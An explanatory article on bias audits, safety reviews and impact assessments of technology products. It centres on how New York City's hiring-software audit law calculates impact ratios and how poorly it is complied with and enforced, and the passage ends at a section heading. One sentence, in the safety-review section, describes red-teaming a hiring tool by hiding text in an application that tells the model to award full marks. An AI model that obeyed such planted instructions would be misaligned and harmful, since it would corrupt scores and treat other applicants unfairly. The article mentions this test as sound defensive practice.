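# Mandatory bias audits, safety reviews and public impact studies for technology products: what they require and who performs them

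## What are bias audits, safety reviews and impact studies?

Bias audits, safety reviews and impact studies are ways of checking whether a technology product harms people. In a bias audit, the reviewer checks whether a system's results differ between groups such as sexes or races. In a safety review, usually done before release, the reviewer checks whether a product could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. An impact study, also called an impact assessment, is a written analysis of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation responsible will do about it. It is called a public impact study when the organisation publishes it or writes it for the public's benefit.

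Since about 2020, governments in North America and Europe have begun to require bias audits, safety reviews or impact studies for hiring software, government decision systems, large online platforms and AI models. The requirements vary a good deal, and even two laws that both use the word "audit" can require quite different things. A company can comply fully with some of these requirements while its product still treats people unequally.

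### One hiring tool, three reviews

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each one out of 100 and passes the highest scorers to a human recruiter. The company rents the tool's general-purpose language model, the kind that also powers chatbots, from a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models). It adds its own instructions, scoring rules and screens. A hospital chain buys the tool to hire nurses and porters. The frontier developer and the software company are both developers. The hospital chain is the deployer because it uses the product on people.

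A bias auditor can ignore nearly all the details of how a hiring tool works. The auditor sorts records of past applicants by sex and race, then counts how many in each group the tool passed on. If 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women got through, the women's selection rate is 0.7 of the men's. This fraction, called the impact ratio, is the central measure in New York City's law on hiring software. Because the audit requires past records, auditors usually work on tools already in use. Where the law requires the employer to publish the ratio, prospective applicants and their lawyers can read it.

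An impact ratio is clear but narrow. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a guide to these methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and DataKind UK, a data science charity, warns that a system can treat men and women alike and still discriminate in some other way. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the people with high scores make good nurses.

A safety reviewer would start with the model underlying the hiring tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on frontier developers, lists four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. The reviewer looks for these risks by attacking the system (red teaming), reading the developer's internal records and interviewing its staff. To test the hiring tool, the reviewer could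 submit an application with hidden text that instructs the model to award full marks. The review should take place before release and again after any big change to the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a redacted version.

It is hard to settle how far such a review should extend. The software company can test its own tool, but it cannot look inside the model it rents. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. Examining only the model is not enough either, because a sound model can still fail inside a product. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost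 access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted service across more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude alone would not have revealed this problem. They also cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

The hospital chain is the most natural choice to write the impact assessment, which it would do before switching the tool on. Its staff would ask which applicants have careers that the model may score wrongly, such as carers who took years out or nurses who trained abroad. They would also ask whether recruiters will ever look below the top scorers, and whether a rejected applicant can get a human to look again. Much of the evidence comes from judgement and consultation. Canada's federal government uses an online questionnaire for its impact assessments. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind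 UK, it covers the stakes of the decision, the vulnerability of the people it concerns and the type of technology. The answers set a risk level, and a higher level brings further requirements. The main readers of an impact assessment are the managers who must decide whether to go ahead. The public can read it only if somebody publishes it.

Some impact studies measure a product's effects after it is in use, rather than forecasting them as the hospital's document would. In 2018 Stanford researchers compared what happened to children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, before and after its child welfare office began using a tool that scores the risk in each referral. They found that accuracy improved moderately among the cases staff chose to investigate and fell slightly among those they turned away, with no large or consistent differences by race.

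### Audits, evaluations and assessments

People in the field often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Legislation can be unclear too. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" in a legal provision may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

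An evaluation tests what a system does. For example, a tester might give the hiring tool 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and record the scores. An audit judges the system against a standard. Davis and colleagues take three conditions for an audit from aviation: an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a stated standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so that a rule about the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. An auditor might use the same 500 pairs, but would then compare the result with a limit set beforehand. An impact assessment sets out likely consequences and a plan for dealing with them, and need not have a pass mark.

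By the aviation standard, many things called AI audits are closer to evaluations. New York City's bias audit is a borderline case because its rules specify what the auditor must calculate but don't define a failing result.

The distinction also matters because weaknesses in a test weaken any audit that relies on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Assessments also vary in scope, and Bogen places them on a scale from open exploration to a single metric. A single metric such as the impact ratio can trigger a definite response, but only open exploration is likely to find a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

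### Where the methods came from

Part of the confusion arises because "audit" came to AI from two sources, one of which was the study of housing discrimination. In spring 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, inquired about advertised homes in 40 US metropolitan areas. The members of each pair were similar in age, income and family size, asked for identical housing, and separately recorded how the agent treated them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) analysed 3,264 of these audits for the US housing department. By its measure of housing availability, the rate of discrimination was 27% in rentals and 15% in sales, so a Black renter who visited four agents had a 72% chance of encountering it at least once. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method from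 these housing studies to researchers who mailed employers fictitious résumés, and then to programs that impersonate website users.

The other source was finance. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress considered sending government auditors into companies, then chose to make companies hire their own. PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech from the body that now oversees US auditors, recounts that when a senator asked the profession's spokesman who audited the auditors, he answered, "Our conscience." *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) found that most public companies already obtained audits before 1934, so the mandate changed less than one might suppose. Impact assessment comes separately from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, now about 55 years old, requires US agencies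 to write a statement before they build, fund or approve certain infrastructure projects. The statement must cover the project's significant environmental effects and the feasible alternatives that could reduce them, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

### Who does the reviewing

The hiring tool's developer could review it in-house. Its engineers know the product best and have full access, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, as well as groupthink, where colleagues stop voicing doubts.

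The company could instead use a hired auditor, an outsider whom it chooses and pays. A hired auditor can see confidential material under contract and brings a new perspective, but being paid by the company may compromise the auditor's independence. Bogen judges independence by who controls which systems the reviewer examines, what questions the reviewer may ask and whether the answers are published. A contract can deny the auditor control over all three.

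A government body may have legal power to demand records and interviews, while other outside reviewers need the company's consent. Governments also test products by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested frontier models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

The remaining auditors are researchers, journalists and campaign groups that test a product without the company's permission or money. They have produced much of the best-known work on algorithmic bias. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs and found that the services misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women most often. Naming the companies seems to have helped reduce these errors. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated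 the test about a year later, error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%, according to Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK.

Uninvited auditors have more freedom but see less of the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that testing a system's outputs doesn't require its maker's cooperation, while a broader audit of how the organisation built it does. Someone could send made-up applications to the hospital chain and count the replies, but would never see the scores. Even that limited access is not guaranteed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

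### What "mandatory" can mean

A law can require a company to conduct a review, publish it, pass it, or act on its findings. Most laws impose only some of these duties.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* describes New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first legally mandated regime of algorithmic bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have been notified. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of the audit. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men therefore still complies with Local Law 144 if it meets these requirements. Ordinary anti-discrimination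 law still applies to that employer, but someone has to invoke it.

A stricter kind of rule requires a product to pass a review before it can be used, as aircraft must before entering service. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, to go through a conformity assessment before sale. Bogen notes that this is largely a check of procedures, such as whether the developer has a working system for managing risk and arrangements for human oversight. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 43 of the Act provides for assessment either by the developer itself, through internal control, or by a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a government. These requirements do not yet bind developers of high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed their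 duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The duty to act on the findings is the one that lawmakers most often leave out or soften. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2023 US bill that did not become law, would have required companies to try to mitigate any "likely material negative impact" identified in their assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and any report that is less than fully positive must include suggested improvements and a timetable. US environmental law requires much less, since an agency must study the damage but may then go ahead. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the law a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). A company that commissions a study voluntarily has even less reason to follow the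 advice. According to Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, Facebook acted against recommendations in the human rights assessment it had commissioned on Myanmar.

Duties to carry out an assessment and publish it can be useful without a duty to act on the findings, but only if someone outside the organization reads them and has the means to press for change. Some current arrangements impose no legal duty. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Britain's AI Risk Management Toolkit for the public sector, published in September 2026, relies mainly on self-assessment.

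| Regime | Type of review | Place | Binding? | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Bias audit of hiring tools | New York City | Yes | Hired auditor |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Impact assessment | Canada (federal government) | Yes, for federal departments | The department itself |
| Digital Services Act | Yearly audit of risks and compliance | European Union | Yes, for the largest platforms and search engines | Hired auditor |
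| AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment before sale | European Union | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 | The developer or a notified body |
| Aircraft certification | Safety review | US, EU and elsewhere | Yes | Independent auditors, under aviation regulators |
| Testing of frontier models before release | Safety review | UK and US | No | Government body |
| White House accord | Outside audit of AI companies | US | No | Hired auditor |
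| AI Risk Management Toolkit | Risk assessment | UK (public sector) | No, guidance | The public body itself |

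## How is a bias audit calculated?

New York City's bias audit can be calculated from a spreadsheet with three columns: each applicant's sex, each applicant's race or ethnicity, and the hiring tool's decision. It is harder to decide which tools need an audit, which applicants to include and how far to trust the result. The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) left most of these decisions to DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. DCWP filled in the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and in an official FAQ dated June 2023.

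### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses statistics, machine learning or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and that helps an employer screen people for hiring or promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP reads that phrase narrowly, so an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets the output overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

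Whether an employer needs an audit can depend on a small difference in how it uses the score. The hospital chain in the earlier example needs one if it interviews only the top scorers, but not if its recruiters give equal weight to the score and their own reading of the CV, because the score then no longer outweighs everything else. Applicants have no practical way to find out which the recruiters do.

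According to the FAQ, the job must also involve working at least part of the time at an office in the city, be a remote post attached to such an office, or involve an employment agency located in the city. The law covers only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. An employer may therefore use unaudited software to search a bank of résumés or to choose whom to invite to apply. If the software passed over women at that stage, the published ratios would not reflect it.

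### Which groups the auditor compares

The council took its list of groups from the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The form dates to 1966 (EEOC, 2026). The city's law refers to "component 1", the demographic part of the form. The EEOC added a second part on pay in 2016 and later dropped it.

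DCWP's sample tables use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories: Hispanic or Latino, white, Black, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor compares men with women, then the seven categories with one another, then all 14 combinations, such as Asian women or Hispanic men.

Local Law 144 defines its groups as those "required to be reported" on the federal form. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement, as NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). An employer could therefore argue that the law will soon refer to no groups at all. The city could reply that the council meant the categories as they stood in 2021. The council could end the argument by writing the list into the law.

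### Which records the auditor uses

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Employers may pool their records, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer with three years of adequate records cannot use test data.

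These rules leave the auditor a lot of discretion. DCWP has not set a threshold for statistical significance or any requirements for test data. It also lets employers limit the records to one region or period, though the summary should explain the choice.

Employers can pool their data even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs, and this can hide a gap between races. Suppose a tool screens 100 white and 100 Black applicants for porters' jobs, and the same numbers for nursing jobs. It selects 50 white and 70 Black applicants as porters, and 50 white and 30 Black applicants as nurses. In the pooled data, the tool selects 100 of 200 applicants of each race, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1.00. For the nursing jobs alone, the ratio is 0.60. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found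 hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

### The formulas

For a tool that sorts people into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor starts with the selection rate:

**Selection rate** = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all people in the group who applied

Some tools give everyone a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, the point with half the applicants above it and half below, and calculates a scoring rate:

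**Scoring rate** = people in the group who score above the median ÷ all people in the group

Either rate then goes into the same final step:

**Impact ratio** = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The group with the highest rate has an impact ratio of 1.00. If every group's ratio is near 1.00, the tool advances all of them at similar rates.

The scoring rate is the weaker of the two measures because it ignores how far above the median anyone falls. When DCWP invited comments on the draft rules, the AI governance company Holistic AI warned that the metric could give misleading results when scores cluster at two separate levels. For example, ten men and ten women take a test with a median score of 50, and five of each score above it, the men all at 90 and the women all at 60. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews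 only candidates scoring above 80 would interview only men.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the tool selects 220 of them. The full calculation looks like this:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 105 | 42% | 0.91 |
| Women | 250 | 115 | 46% | 1.00 |
| White | 400 | 180 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.89 |
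| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 50 | 25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects Black women at 60% of the rate of white women or Black men. An employer that looked only at the first four rows would see little to worry about, because the lower ratio there is 0.91 by sex (for men) and 0.89 by race.

The separate comparisons miss this because each one averages Black women with a group that did well. Four in five of the women are white, so the women's 46% rate mostly reflects the white women's 50%. Among Black applicants, the men's 50% pulls the average up to 40%. A tool can therefore treat women well on average, and Black people nearly as well as white people, and still treat Black women badly. Comparing the combined groups, as DCWP requires, reveals this, which may be why DCWP requires it.

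### The four-fifths rule

The usual test of whether a ratio such as 0.60 is low enough to matter is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the rule, as given in EEOC (2024), federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example, the ratio for Black women is well below the 0.80 threshold, and the ratio for White men is exactly 0.80.

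The rule is meant to prompt an investigation, not settle its outcome. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Unlike the city's audit, the guidelines require records by sex and by racial or ethnic group but not by combinations of the two, so an employer could stop at 0.89 and find no adverse impact. Federal agencies also look first at the whole hiring process and will not usually examine a single stage if the final result shows no adverse impact, whereas New York's audit examines the tool on its own.

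New York adopted the ratio from the federal guidelines but not the four-fifths threshold. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the guidelines, but its audit has no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can be challenged over it only under ordinary discrimination law.

That law is shifting. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that making employers liable for unequal results pushes them towards unconstitutional racial quotas unless courts confine such liability narrowly. It accepted that statistical gaps can still be part of the evidence of deliberate discrimination. The opinion did not change any law. An attorney quoted by SHRM, the association of human resources managers, pointed out that private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal results and that courts still cite the guidelines. But according to the National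 Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not alter New York's formulas, which are set by the city's own rules, but it would remove official backing from the number most readers use to interpret them.

### How much can 50 people show?

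In the example, the tool selected 15 of 50 Black women, which gave them a ratio of 0.60. Five more selections would have raised it to 0.80, so any conclusion drawn from the ratio needs some care.

A standard significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this wide if the tool treated two groups alike. For Black women (15 of 50) and white women (100 of 200), the result is about once in 100. But comparing the lowest group with the highest exaggerates the evidence, because some group will always have the lowest rate. A test of all four groups together gives about three in 100, which is still fairly strong evidence that the tool's results differ between groups.

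The size of the gap is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.38 to 0.94. A sample of 50 Black women is therefore large enough to make equal treatment look doubtful, but too small to establish that the true ratio is below four-fifths (0.80). With ten times as many people in every group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.69, entirely below four-fifths.

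A real audit has up to 14 combined groups, which makes false alarms much more likely. If an unbiased tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of being selected, and each of the 14 groups had 50 people, the highest selection rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38% by chance alone. The impact ratio for the lowest group would then be about 0.61, almost exactly the figure for Black women in the example.

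DCWP's answer to small numbers is to let the auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and rate, so a reader with a calculator can recover the missing ratio. The trouble is that 2% is a share and reliability depends on a count. DCWP's own sample tables show the problem from both sides:

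- In the larger table, with 2,571 people, the only combined group below four-fifths is Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.789. There are 17 of them and the tool selected seven. One more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could leave this ratio out.
- In the smaller table, with 168 people, two groups have just four members each. Four is 2.4% of 168, so the auditor must calculate their ratios. One of these groups ties for the highest rate because three of its four members scored above the median. Had the fourth done so too, every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter.

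JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, advises caution with ratios from samples this small. The federal guidelines more usefully suggest looking at results over a longer period or from similar use of the tool elsewhere. If a group of 50 had a ratio of 0.60 this year and again next year, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the cause of the difference would still be unknown. The Black women who applied might have had less experience, or the tool might have marked them down for something irrelevant that they had in common.

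### The summary, the notice and the auditor

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each category, and the number of people in the "unknown" category. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and must keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool for an employment decision. It does not have to publish the auditor's full report.

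Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Under the statute, it must also "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rules specify that they do not require the employer to provide an alternative process. The employer may therefore refuse a candidate's request for a human reader, unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation.

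The ten-day wait worried large employers. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP in a comment on the draft rules that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year and that delaying each one would prolong staff shortages. The FAQ largely removes the problem by letting an employer put one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any job, whenever it is advertised. This is convenient for the hospital, but an applicant may never see the notice.

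As for who does the calculating, the statute requires only "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". DCWP defines this as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement, and rules out anyone who:

- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the tool's vendor or with an employer that uses or plans to use it; or
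- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit.

The definition does not require auditors to show competence, and DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The software vendor may commission the audit of its own product, although the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit is done. A fee for the audit evidently does not count as a disqualifying financial interest, because if it did, almost nobody could do the work. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected during the consultation that the law defines the impact ratio but not the procedures that would show whether an auditor had done the job properly. DCWP's final rules give a good deal of detail on the ratio but very little on how the auditor should check the data behind it.

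### What the calculation leaves out

The required ratios leave out age and disability because the EEO-1 form does not cover them. The federal guidelines omit them too. An auditor could easily add age by comparing applicants over and under 40, and the law does not forbid it. Disability fits the formula badly because a single ratio for "disabled applicants" would average people whom the same tool affects differently. A timed video interview, for example, might shut out an applicant with a stammer but make no difference to one who uses a wheelchair. The law's main protection for disabled applicants is the line in the notice explaining how to ask for an accommodation.

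The audit also does not test how well the tool picks workers. A program that chose names at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00, given enough applicants. Under the federal guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally show that the procedure is valid, for instance with data linking scores to later job performance, and must look for an equally valid alternative with less impact. Without such evidence, a reader of New York's summary can't tell whether a ratio of 0.60 comes from a sound test of a skill the job requires or from a requirement unrelated to the job. Some fairness measures take the accuracy of a tool's predictions into account, but they can conflict with the impact ratio and with each other.

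The summary also does not show how the tool compares with the people it replaced, and the law does not require anyone to measure their ratio. A ratio of 0.85 looks poor beside 1.00, but it would look good if human recruiters had a ratio of 0.70. One commenter on the draft rules, identified only as Tim, fairly complained that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds leaves no record that anyone could audit.

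When an employer doesn't know a person's race or sex, DCWP forbids the auditor to infer it, for example from a name or photograph. This avoids a source of error, but it leaves everyone who didn't give their race or sex out of the ratios. In the larger of DCWP's sample tables, the ratios leave out 250 people, in addition to the 2,571 they count. The summary must state how many people were left out, but it doesn't have to state how many of them the tool selected.

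Enough data can be missing to change the result. Suppose 30 more Black women had applied in the worked example and left the form blank. The true ratio for Black women would be 0.88 if the tool selected 20 of them and 0.38 if it selected none, but the employer would publish 0.60 in both cases.

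## Has New York City's bias audit law worked?

By November 2024, 16 months after Local Law 144 took effect, researchers had found bias audits from only 31 organisations, in a city with many thousands of employers. The law leaves so much to employers' judgement that outsiders cannot tell how many audits there should have been or whether hiring has become fairer.

### A search by 155 students

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant might. In autumn 2023, they checked 391 employers, drawn largely from those that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. They counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers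 then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the results private, or posted them on a page that the students never reached. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers can send notices to applicants by email or post, and the students did not apply for any jobs. Only some of these explanations involve violations, and outsiders cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the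 law.

Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, because the duty to audit depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's score. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found more audits, but not many more. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software probably falls outside Local Law 144, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the shortfall.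 The follow-up rate is more telling, because audits are meant to be yearly and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

### Why an employer might keep its audit private

Wright and colleagues found the published results suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they examined were below 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. Either the tools treat people fairly or employers with bad results are not publishing them.

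The auditors' accounts support the second explanation. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. At least one employer took its audit down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

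Keeping an audit private can be a sensible financial decision, especially for an employer with a poor result. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job or per applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence. Publishing the audit gives the employer no legal protection from such a suit.

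Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against employment practices with unequal results. Employers now have less reason to fear a federal case if they publish a low ratio, although applicants can still sue. But that fear was also supposed to push employers towards fairer tools, so its decline weakens the city's law in that respect.

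### What the published audits are worth

The results look worse in the larger collection than in the students' sample. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier count, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. It also does not show that half the tools are biased, since small groups often produce low ratios by chance. All the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

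Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each impact ratio. Under the extreme, worst-case assumption that all of them belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If they had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8.

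Some of the audits were badly done. More than half (54%) included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's formula requires. One auditor used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Another used applicant scores produced by a random number generator, so its audit gave applicants no information about the tool.

Other audits followed the rules but were still hard to use. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, carried out by DCI Consulting Group, that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The most likely reason is that the employers had pooled their data, which the city allows. If so, a reader of JetBlue's audit cannot tell how JetBlue itself treated its applicants.

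### What the auditors could see

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other specialists, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees' most common practical difficulty was getting the data. The law places its duties on employers, but they usually rent the tool from a vendor, which holds many of the records. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems and personal data, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access altogether. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed.

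Auditors who did get data had wide freedom to choose what to include. The same auditor said it would be easy, in bad faith, to "pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors inferred race or sex from applicants' names, which DCWP forbids. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were men and half were women, roughly as in the US population, which would make any ratio by sex worthless.

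The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor is. Some saw no conflict in both auditing and advising a client, while others thought an auditor should not advise a client on fixing its tool. Two who took this stricter view declined to call themselves auditors, and said wider consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits. For some early audits, the employer used another of its own departments, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough.

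These interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and the people who accepted may not be typical. Auditors also have a commercial interest in laws that require more auditing. Still, several auditors described shortcuts in their own trade, which they had no obvious reason to invent.

### The state comptroller checks the city

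Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue an employer for skipping the audit, so enforcement depends on DCWP. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said in her prepared remarks (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025) that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and took an "education-first approach".

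The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a much harsher assessment in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors had phoned 311, the city's public information line, with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for DCI, the firm that audited the HireVue tools, and would presumably gain from stricter enforcement.)

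The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. Even if the complaint line worked perfectly, applicants would rarely know when to call. They would need to know that a tool had scored them, that the employer had relied on the score enough for the law to apply, and that the tool had no valid audit. The notice is supposed to tell them about the tool, but an employer that ignores the law or considers itself exempt won't send one.

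DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. When the state comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could call on the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither.

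These 32 companies, all of which had published something, came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The comparison shows that DCWP missed problems in audits it reviewed. It does not cover the much larger number of employers that had published no audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and another in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office and closer review of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state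 had found.

The refusals matter more than the promises. DCWP is right that nobody has proved widespread non-compliance, but proving it would require looking at employers that have published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it did and that the agency rarely used that power.

### The case for the law

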